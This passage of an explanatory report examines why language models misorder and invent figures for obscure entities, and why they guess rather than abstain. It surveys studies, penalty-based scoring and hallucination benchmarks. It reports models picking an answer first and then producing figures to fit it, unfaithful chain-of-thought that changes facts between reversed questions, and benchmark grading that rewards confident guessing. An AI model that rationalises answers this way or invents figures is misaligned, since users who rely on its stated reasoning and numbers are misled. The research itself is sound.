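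The researchers express such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. For the distance between a model's two figures (on a log scale), *d* rose from about 0.04 in the 1-billion models to about 0.79 in the 32-billion ones. If the distances in both groups follow a bell curve, a random comparison in which a 32-billion model followed its figures has a wider distance than a random one in which it followed the cues about 71% of the time. For a 1-billion model, this happens about 51% of the time, close to chance.

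Lehmann and colleagues interpret this as a larger model's ability to select the better strategy, which they call a kind of "meta-cognitive capability". A simpler explanation may be that stored values and surface cues both influence every choice, and the values prevail more often when the difference between them is wide, without any selection between strategies. The study looked only at outputs, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, the small models erred because the order of names overrode values that were accurate enough to answer the question.

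### Right order from wrong figures

A model can get two figures quite wrong and still compare them correctly if they are far apart. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Merging Generated and Retrieved Knowledge for Open-Domain QA*, had ChatGPT write background passages that another model then used to answer quiz questions. One question was whether Keith Bostic or Jerry Glanville, two men from American football, is younger. ChatGPT wrote that Bostic was born on 8 January 1956 and Glanville on 14 October 1941. Bostic was born five years later than that, on 17 January 1961, but the second model still answered correctly that he is younger. ChatGPT would have had to date his birth more than nineteen years too early to reverse the order.

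The researchers concluded that comparison questions are less sensitive to hallucinated passages than questions that require a chain of facts. This helps a user who only wants the order, but it can mislead someone who also relies on the dates, because the right answer makes the false date more believable. This is the outcome described in the first section, where the ordering is right but the figures are wrong.

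A simple model shows how often this should happen. Let the true values be *x* and *y*, with *x* larger by a ratio *r* = *x*/*y*. Suppose that the language model's estimate of each value is off by a random factor, and that the logarithm of this factor follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The difference between the logarithms of the two estimates is then

ln *r* + (error in ln *x* − error in ln *y*).

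If the two errors are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of *s*√2. The order comes out right whenever the whole expression is above zero, and the probability of that is

P(right order) = Φ(ln *r* / (*s*√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

With *s* = 1, about two estimates in three fall within a factor of 2.7 of the truth, so a model could easily estimate a firm's capital of 20 million yuan as 8 million or 50 million. In the knowledge base used for the 2023 test, Xingye's capital was 4.46 times Dongwu's. At that ratio, estimates this poor would still give the right order about 85% of the time. At a ratio of 1.2, the probability drops to 55%. The table also covers other error sizes and a ratio of 1.7, the brokers' true ratio in August 2023. These calculations are illustrative, since nobody has measured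 *s* for registered capital.

| Typical error of each estimate | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1.7 | *r* = 4.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.3 (*s* = 0.25) | 70% | 93% | over 99% |
| Factor of 1.6 (*s* = 0.5) | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| Factor of 2.7 (*s* = 1) | 55% | 65% | 85% |
| Factor of 7.4 (*s* = 2) | 53% | 57% | 70% |

With *s* = 1, an estimated figure is within 5% of the true value about 4% of the time, and both figures are that close about once in 600 tries. A model could therefore rank firms like the two in the knowledge base correctly in 85% of cases but almost never give two correct figures.

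Errors that affect both estimates equally cancel out, so a model that mistakes the unit for both firms still puts them in the same order. The assumption that errors average out to zero is more doubtful for obscure firms. If a model has no information about a firm, its estimate will centre on a typical firm's capital rather than on this firm's. When that is true of both firms, the estimates bear no relation to the true values, and the model is as likely to get the order wrong as right, whatever the ratio between those values. The formula suits a model with rough knowledge of both values, such as one trained on a good deal of text about two rivers.

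### Figures produced to fit the choice

As a remedy, Lehmann and colleagues let the three Qwen3 models write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before answering, so that they could recall both values and compare them. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and internal consistency by nearly as much. The effects of order, popularity and association became negligible in the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, but order still had a strong effect in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

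Consistency was still far below 100%, and the model's written reasoning suggests why. In many of the traces the researchers read, the model seemed to choose an answer before recalling any numbers, and then produced figures that supported it. They read only a sample and give no count, so the study does not establish how common this is.

In one example, Qwen3-32B had to name the shorter of two rivers, the Breg and the Krka. The Breg is 49 km long and the Krka 73 km. In its reasoning, the model first placed the Breg in Croatia, although it is in Germany. It then wrote that the Krka is a bit longer, and only afterwards estimated the lengths, giving about 70 km for the Krka and "maybe around 30 kilometers? Or is it the other way around?" for the Breg. It gave no further figures. It wrote instead that the Krka is famous for its waterfalls and that a longer river would have more such features, and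 concluded that the Breg is shorter.

The model's choice of the Krka is correct. But when the researchers asked for the two lengths directly, the same model gave 120 km for the Breg and 76 km for the Krka, which would make the Breg longer. The choice therefore counts as right but inconsistent. The model's argument from waterfalls puts the popularity cue into words. A user who saw only a final answer with the lengths 30 and 70 km would have no reason to suspect that the model had chosen the river before giving the lengths.

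In another trace, Qwen3-32B correctly ordered Mount Davis and the French mountain Grand Colombier by height, but it misplaced Mount Davis in West Virginia instead of Pennsylvania. It also gave the mountain's height as 4,863 feet (1,482 metres) instead of 979 metres. The wrong figure is the height of Spruce Knob, the highest mountain in West Virginia, so the model may have attached a real number to the wrong mountain.

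### Reversed questions put to larger models

Like Lehmann and colleagues, Chan and colleagues tested models only up to 32 billion parameters. The closest evidence on larger models comes from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), which used a different question format. The study asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite yes-or-no questions, such as whether one film came out later than another and then the reverse. A model that gives the same answer to both questions has contradicted itself. Each model answered every question ten times, after reasoning step by step.

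The researchers flagged a pair only if the model contradicted itself systematically. Its accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 points, in line with a general leaning towards yes or no on that kind of question. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini did this on 13.49% of pairs, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14% (seven pairs) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short allowance for reasoning, on 0.04% (two pairs). These models are no longer current, but the better ones were already far more consistent than the small models in the river test. The percentages from the two tests are not directly comparable, because a leaning towards "yes" is a different bias from a preference for the first name, and this test did not count occasional contradictions.

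When models contradicted themselves, they often changed the facts to suit the answer, for example by giving the same film one release date in reply to the first question and another in reply to its reverse. In the median model, 52% of the flagged pairs involved altered facts but the same line of argument. This resembles the Qwen3 traces, but the models may simply have recalled different facts because the questions were worded differently. Arcuschin and colleagues doubt that wording explains every case, because only the argument changed in a median of 18% of flagged pairs, and because they could partly detect the bias inside a model before it had written any reasoning. It is less clear whether wording explains the pairs where only the facts changed.

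The result most relevant to obscure companies is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was undecided less often when it could reason for longer. With up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, it gave at least one undecided answer, such as a refusal for lack of information, on 27.1% of the questions. With up to 64,000 tokens, that fell to 6.5%, but slightly more pairs met the test for contradiction. About 80% of the contradictory pairs in the long version had drawn at least one undecided answer in the short version. More reasoning helped the Qwen3 models use what they knew, but the researchers found cases where Claude lacked the facts and invented grounds for a yes or a no instead of sensibly declining to answer.

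### From famous rivers to little-known firms

All three studies tested entities that are well known compared with a small private company. Lehmann and colleagues chose the most viewed entities of each kind, and Arcuschin and colleagues filtered out obscure ones. In the training text that Chan and colleagues searched, even Luxembourg appeared 6.8 million times. A valve maker might appear a few times or never. For this reason, and because invalid answers were removed and most of the models were small, none of the percentages above can serve as an error rate for comparisons of registered capital.

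The figures would almost certainly be worse for rarer entities. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), a test of longer texts that models write about rivers, natural disasters and cars, found that in English every model it covered, including OpenAI's GPT-5, was less accurate on rarer entities. Rivers had the lowest scores of the three subjects, and relative errors in river length were smaller for popular rivers. The paper also reports an error in the reference data. Wikidata listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia listed it as 156 miles. Lehmann and colleagues also took their true values from Wikidata, so a few correct answers in their study may have been marked wrong.

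Fame would also be of little use as a cue for choosing between two unknown firms. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' judgements of which entity is more popular with how often each entity appeared in the training text. The average correlation was about 0.74 across all entities, but only 0.28 among the 200 rarest of each type. Part of the drop is statistical, because correlations shrink within any narrow range, and the correlation was also lower among the 200 most frequent entities, at 0.45. Still, models appear to be poor at judging which of two rare names is better known.

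A model that knows nothing about either firm would have only the sound of the names and their order to go on. A firm called Stone Heron Heavy Industries might seem larger than one called Lantern Ferry Crafts, whatever the register contains. If the names don't suggest an answer, a model that must choose could well go by their order, as the small models did.

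## A stranger's birthday: why models guess instead of abstaining

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors. They told the model to reply with the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. The researchers also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave the wrong title and the wrong year, although ChatGPT named the right university.

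Like a small company's registered capital, a little-known person's birthday is an exact value that few documents contain and nobody can work out from other facts. The prompt practically invited DeepSeek-V3 to abstain, but it guessed. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, offer an explanation. They argue that early training makes a model produce plausible falsehoods, and that the way most tests are graded then gives developers little reason to train it to stop.

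### Facts that follow no pattern

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. The result is a base model, which developers then train further to act as an assistant. The first part of the argument covers only base models.

A base model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so one could use it as a classifier that accepts statements as true if they are above a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues consider testing this classifier on a mixture in which half the statements are true and half are random false ones. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on this test. Models rarely misspell words because they can learn spelling patterns from examples. But no pattern connects Kalai's name to his birthday, so a model that has never seen the date cannot tell it from the other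 364 days.

The researchers use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will face a fact it has never seen. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings were of species that appear only once in the notebook, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact occurs exactly once, estimates how often the next question will concern a fact that never occurred in training. The model may well have memorised the facts it saw once, and its errors fall mainly on the ones it never saw.

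For a model trained on *N* examples, the theorem gives this lower limit, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the singleton rate and *m* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest, if questions differ). The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to answers that each get more than 1/*m* and how often those answers occur in real text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could predict text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

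The theorem also assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from equally likely options and independently of all other questions, and that each answer can be written in only one way. The training examples must contain no errors, though they may contain "I don't know", and users' questions must cover the same things in the same proportions as the training examples.

Suppose a model trains on 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of a person's birthday. The singleton rate is 20%. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5. If δ is zero, the model must get at least 18.0% of birthday questions wrong. The theorem also shows that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to 20.1%, which is close to this lower bound. With the same singleton rate but only a million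 statements, the lower bound drops to 7.7%. With 10,000 statements, it falls below zero and no longer constrains the error rate.

Registered capital fits these conditions only roughly. Companies favour round sums, so a guessed sum is right more often than a guessed birthday. If there were fifty equally likely sums, the second term would be 2/49, or about 4 percentage points. But the limit is an average over all questions, including those about famous entities, and someone who asks only about small private firms will ask for facts the model lacks far more often. If a model has never seen the capital of one firm in five, it lacks at least one figure for 36% of randomly chosen pairs.

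The theorem has no bearing on the choice between the two firms. That question has only one wrong answer, so the second term alone is 2, which puts the limit below zero.

### Objections to the lower limit

People use assistants rather than base models, and a model could avoid all of these errors by abstaining on unfamiliar names. Its δ would then be about as large as the singleton rate, and the limit would vanish. Kalai and colleagues accept this. They describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable too. An earlier proof by Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, also covers only calibrated models, and it leaves out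 prompts and abstention.

Another criticism, from *Innovation* (2026), is that the earlier proof counts as a fact any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 paper avoids this by dividing statements into valid and erroneous ones, but it assumes that all the training text is valid. That assumption fails for registered capital, since the 1.5 billion yuan listed for Dongwu was once correct and later false. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the training text to make models err more, so the limit still applies when the text contains outdated figures.

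Invented references are a harder case because publications usually appear in many places, such as journals, CVs and reference lists. Their singleton rate should therefore be low, yet models are notorious for making them up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reply in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the argument, that a lower limit on errors does not rule out further errors. They suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it means that a low singleton rate does not guarantee correct answers. A model could have seen a company's registered capital several times and still get it wrong.

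### What a guess is worth

According to the second part of the argument, later training has not solved the problem because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used tests they examined grade this way. The tenth gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

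The *Nature* version compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions by Wei and colleagues. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to charge for wrong answers and to tell the model the price in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence level that the tester chooses. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

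*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering pays if this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, and cancelling the term *pt* on both sides leaves *p* > *t*. A model should therefore answer only if it is more than *t* confident. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but the *Nature* version has the right number.)

This works much better for birthdays than for comparisons, because a blind choice between two companies has a 50% chance of being right. The table gives the expected score for a blind guess at a birthday, a blind choice between two companies, and a choice based on a clue that is right 61% of the time. The 61% figure is how often the more popular river was also the longer one in Lehmann and colleagues' data.

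| Confidence required (*t*) | Penalty | Birthday, blind | Comparison, blind | Comparison, 61% clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.99 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.99 | −1.00 | −0.56 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.97 | −4.00 | −2.90 |

With any penalty above 1/364 of a point for a wrong answer, a blind guess at a birthday scores worse on average than abstaining. For a blind comparison, the penalty must exceed a whole point, and for a comparison made with the 61% clue, it must exceed 1.56 points. A tester can lower the penalty needed by requiring both figures to be correct as well. If two invented figures are both right one time in a hundred, as in the earlier example, any penalty above 1/99 of a point makes abstaining the better option.

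### A test of scoring with penalties

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four then-leading models that have since been superseded. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. It then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty.

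| Model | Correct, no safeguard | Correct, safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Wrong, safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's wrong answers by two thirds, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty they tried. Stating the rule also helped by itself, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 with a one-point penalty and no safeguard. But the models remained overconfident. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points and would have done better by declining every question.

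Asking a model the same question twice would probably catch fewer hallucinated comparisons than invented dates, because two random guesses at a birthday match about once in 365 tries, while two random choices between the same two companies match half the time. A model that always picks the first name would give the same answer every time unless the tester swapped the order of the names. It would be better to ask for both companies' figures each time and check whether each figure stays the same.

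The experiment shows that accuracy scores make a useful safeguard look bad, but not that they caused today's models to guess. Kalai and colleagues infer that causal link from how developers use scores to select data, methods and models, which is plausible but hard to test from outside. They also concede that ordinary users rarely state a penalty for errors, so a model that abstains well when told the penalty may still guess in everyday use.

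### Training with a reward for abstaining

Developers can also build the penalty into reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the usual scheme, in which a correct answer receives a reward, abstaining receives nothing and a wrong answer receives a fixed penalty λ. If the reward is 1, the same algebra as before shows that answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). The TruthRL method sets λ to 1, so the threshold is 50%.

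That break-even point is unfortunate for comparisons. A model that would choose blindly between two companies gains nothing by abstaining, and with even a slight clue it does better to name one. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, has nearly the same break-even point. Its basic reward for refusing is 1 minus the estimated chance of answering correctly, so refusing is the better choice only if that chance is below one half, although an added penalty meant to stabilize training can shift this threshold. A model trained with either reward might learn to decline questions about strangers' birthdays and still rank obscure firms. This follows from the arithmetic, but nobody appears to have measured it.

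A higher penalty raises the threshold, but a model trained with one fixed penalty has only one threshold. The Reinforced Hesitation method trains a separate model for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* trains a single model to follow whatever confidence target it receives, and reports that this largely preserves the model's general abilities. A model that followed a 90% target would decline a blind comparison.

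*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. The experiments included mathematics problems, which a model can often work out, unlike a company's capital. But too much abstention can stall training. If a model abstains in every attempt at a question, every attempt earns the same reward, and a method that learns by comparing attempts has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about this kind of collapse and how to repair it.

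*CalibraRL* (2026) applies the idea to answers based on retrieved documents. It estimates a model's confidence by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. This average could be misleading for a comparison. Suppose a model names Stone Heron Valve in four tokens. The first has a probability of 50%, and the other three, which only complete the name, each have a probability of nearly 100%. The average is about 88%, although the model had only about a 50% chance of choosing that name.

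### How a model registers an unfamiliar name

A model can learn when to abstain only if something inside it distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in two small versions of Google's open model Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact it was asked for wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate signals, to look for signals that were active for only one group.

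The researchers found signals that worked for all four kinds of entity. A "known" signal was active for "Yellow Submarine", and an "unknown" signal was active for the invented song "Turquoise Submarine". When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" signal, the smaller Gemma model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they removed it, the model refused much less often. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up player, but it invented an answer when they strengthened the "known" signal. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

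Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When continuing a text about which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model wrote "Pickleball", but when answering as an assistant, it said it could find no record of an athlete with this name. A group of "can't answer" signals seems to be active by default when a user asks the assistant something, and signals for familiar names suppress them. The name Michael Jordan activates these familiarity signals, so the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the familiarity signals for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

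The model can mistake recognising a name for knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors. The familiarity signals were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. When the researchers suppressed these signals strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too.

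A company's name could have the same effect. A model may recognise the name Dongwu Securities without having stored the firm's registered capital. The name would then suppress the refusal, and the model would produce a plausible sum. This is an inference, because neither study tested companies or questions with two names. It is consistent with ChatGPT's false figure of 10 billion yuan for Dongwu, but so are other explanations. If it is right, moderately well-known firms may be riskier to ask about than firms the model has never encountered.

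The evidence for the mechanism has gaps. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the signals far more than they normally vary to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" signals did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

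### Wrong answers despite knowledge

A model can give a false answer even when it knows the fact. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking each model every trivia question six times. They counted a model as ignorant of a fact if it never gave the right answer and as knowing it if it was right all six times. They left out the cases in between. They then changed the prompts for the questions a model knew and asked again.

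The models now got between 4% and 24% of these questions wrong. The highest error rates came from prompts that began with three examples of false answers. But even when a prompt asked for "entirely factual and precise" answers, the models got 4% to 12% wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but with this prompt it answered "Arctic fox".

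Simhi and colleagues then tried to correct both kinds of error by adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any issues in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model and prompt, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors they made because they didn't know it. If a model never stored an obscure company's registered capital, no wording can extract it, so the model has to look the figure up or abstain.

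Retrieval can supply a missing figure, but it doesn't change how tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search fails, a model still gains from guessing under right-or-wrong grading. Retrieval also may not prevent a model from making mistakes about things it knows. In the river test, small models often picked the shorter river even though their own figures put the two in the right order. A model that has just read both companies' register entries could make the same mistake.

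## Obscure facts from memory: how often current models are wrong

Nobody appears to have published how often current models invent a comparison of two companies' registered capital, in Chinese or any other language. The closest measurements come from tests of single obscure facts. In the most recent one, four leading models gave between about 2 and 17 wrong answers per 100 questions. The models differ in how many facts they can recall, but even more in how often they guess when they can't recall one. The models that guess often would probably do much worse on a fact as rare as a small company's capital.

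### What AA-Omniscience asks

Jackson and colleagues designed AA-Omniscience around questions that only an expert in the field could answer. A program that runs on GPT-5 turns facts from authoritative sources into questions with one short, exact answer, and rewrites or discards the ambiguous ones. To make sure the questions were hard enough, the researchers also tried them on models from many developers. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

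One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. The grader, a language model, marks "25" as partially correct because it is not precise enough and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model being tested replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the grader counts the question as not attempted. Another question asks which Arkansas county contained a 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 court case.

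A question about one company's registered capital has much the same form as the test's questions. But the test's prompt includes an instruction that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Few users add such an instruction, so models probably guess more in everyday use than they do on the test.

All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries such as the United States and Britain. Fewer than 2% of the original questions were about facts first made public in 2025, so the test hardly measures how often a model gives an outdated figure, as happened with Dongwu's capital in the 2023 test.

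In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, replaced the question set. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's description of its methods, lists 3,000 questions in version 1.1, down from 6,000. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. It warns against comparing scores directly across the two versions, though Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that models scored only about 2 points lower on average on the new questions, on a scale from −100 to 100.

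### Wrong answers per hundred questions

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer fully correctly, so the share of all questions that it got wrong is given by

error rate = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, set to high reasoning effort, had an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Out of every 100 questions, it answered 58 correctly, got about 5 wrong (11% of the other 42), and declined or only partly answered about 37.

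The test's main score, the net score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which applies the one-point penalty discussed in the previous section. Missing figures can be calculated from the net score and the accuracy. For example, Artificial Analysis currently lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so the model gets about 12 questions in 100 wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57% (12 of the 21 questions it doesn't answer correctly). In the table, "about" marks values calculated this way or with the formula above. The last column leaves out partially correct answers.

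| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 questions | Wrong share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort) | 79% | about 57% | about 12 | about 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max effort) | about 65% | 50% | about 17 | about 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 11% | 4 to 5 | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 4% | about 2 | about 4% |

Fable 5.2 has both the highest accuracy and the highest hallucination rate of the four. When it lacks an answer, it makes one up more than half the time. Argon almost never does so, but it fully answers fewer than half of the questions. Fable 5.2 is therefore the better choice for a user who checks every answer, while Argon is safer for one who doesn't.

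The published figures for OpenAI's models allow only rough estimates. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 50%, the same as Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 had the highest net score of all models just before Carbon's release, so GPT-6 Astra was at most equally accurate and gave at least as many wrong answers, about 17 or more per 100. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, ranks second in accuracy, behind Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

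Models have improved a great deal in a year. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that the best models scored only slightly above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the top score, 4.8, with 36% of its answers correct and about 31% wrong. Fable 5.2 has more than twice the accuracy and well under half as many errors, even though the new question set is slightly harder. But the hallucination rate has not fallen, at about 49% for Claude 4.1 Opus and about 57% for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's best model now makes fewer errors because it can answer more of the questions, not because it has become better at declining the rest.

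The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. Out of 100 questions, there are about nine that Fable 5.2 neither answers fully nor gets wrong. If it learned the answer to one of these, it would still give 12 wrong answers, but out of 20 questions it didn't answer fully instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so learning the extra fact would lower Fable's overall score very slightly.

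A model can also get a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate on the current list, 8%. A model that small can hardly know many specialist facts, so it presumably declines most of the questions.

None of these scores is specific to company figures. Business is one of the six domains, but Artificial Analysis rescales each domain's published scores to run from the worst model to the best, so readers can see which model leads a domain but not how often it was wrong.

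### Facts that a model chooses to state

AA-Omniscience tests models on facts its makers selected, whereas Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, let the models choose which facts to state. They gave each model the name of an entity and asked it to list everything it knew about that entity in short statements such as "Marie Curie, birthplace, Warsaw". A model that did not know the entity was supposed to return an empty list. The researchers tested 20 models on 500 entities from a set of 10,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia articles.

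For each entity, the researchers gathered the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages, from which a language model extracted an average of 110 reference statements. Precision is the share of a model's statements that the collected texts support, and recall is the share of the reference statements that the model's list covers. GPT-5.4 had a recall of 26.4% and a precision of 84.4%, so about 16% of its statements lacked support. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall of the 20 models, at 34.9%, but its precision was only 64.0%.

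A statement without support is not necessarily false, because it may be true and simply missing from the collected texts. The language model that judged the statements also made mistakes. It accepted only 91.5% of statements taken straight from Wikipedia, and it accepted 2.2% of statements that the researchers had falsified by swapping in a value from another entity. If *t* is the share of GPT-5.4's statements that are really true, and the judge treated them the same way, then

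0.844 = 0.915*t* + 0.022(1 − *t*),

which gives *t* ≈ 0.92. By this estimate, GPT-5.4 made about 8 false statements in 100. The estimate is rough, because a subtly wrong number is harder to catch than a swapped value, while true statements that the texts don't contain push it the other way.

Even 8% is a flattering figure for anyone who wants to compare two companies. A model that may choose its facts can stick to the ones it knows best, such as a firm's industry and home city. A user who asks about registered capital takes that choice away. The study contains a hint of what happens under pressure. When the prompt asked for longer lists, the precision of DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 68.6% to between 49% and 55%. GPT-5.4's fell only from 77.7% to between 71% and 73%, while its recall rose from 20.7% to 27.4%. (The models did not use extended reasoning in this part of the study, so these values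 are not comparable with the earlier ones.)

Reasoning effort had a similar effect on one model. Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 entities at low effort and for 15 at high effort. Its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, and its precision dropped from 85.3% to 76.9%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed little overall. In AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also undecided less often when it had more room to reason about yes-or-no comparisons. Longer reasoning seems to increase some models' tendency to answer as well as their ability, so the highest setting may not be the safest one for an obscure figure.

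### Rarer facts and invented names

Researchers have known for several years that models do worse on rare facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2023) introduced PopQA, which has about 14,000 questions on entities whose popularity was measured by Wikipedia page views. Models were less accurate on less popular entities. Larger models were better mainly on the popular entities, whereas retrieval helped most with the unpopular ones. For *WildHallucinations* (2024), Zhao, Goyal and colleagues had models write about nearly 8,000 entities from real conversations with chatbots. About half had no Wikipedia page, and models made more false statements about these. Adding retrieval reduced the errors only slightly.

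SimpleQA is also hard, because its question writers looked for facts that versions of GPT-4 got wrong. The best model in the original 2024 paper, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered about 43% correctly from memory. In the later test by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro reached 71%. Scale has therefore helped with hard questions more than the early PopQA results might have suggested. But *The Chronicles of RiDiC* found that even GPT-5 was still less accurate on rarer rivers, disasters and cars.

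The entities in these tests are still far better documented than a small valve maker. Giordano and Razniewski, for example, excluded Wikipedia articles shorter than 2,000 characters, and most small private companies have no article.

According to the formula for the error rate, as accuracy approaches zero, the error rate approaches the hallucination rate, because the model can answer almost no questions correctly. Suppose each model knew the registered capital of only 5% of such small companies and guessed as often as it does on the AA-Omniscience questions it fails to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon would then give a wrong figure for about 10% of the companies, Opus 5.5 for 48% and Fable 5.2 for 54%. Fable would make more errors than Opus, although it makes fewer on AA-Omniscience itself.

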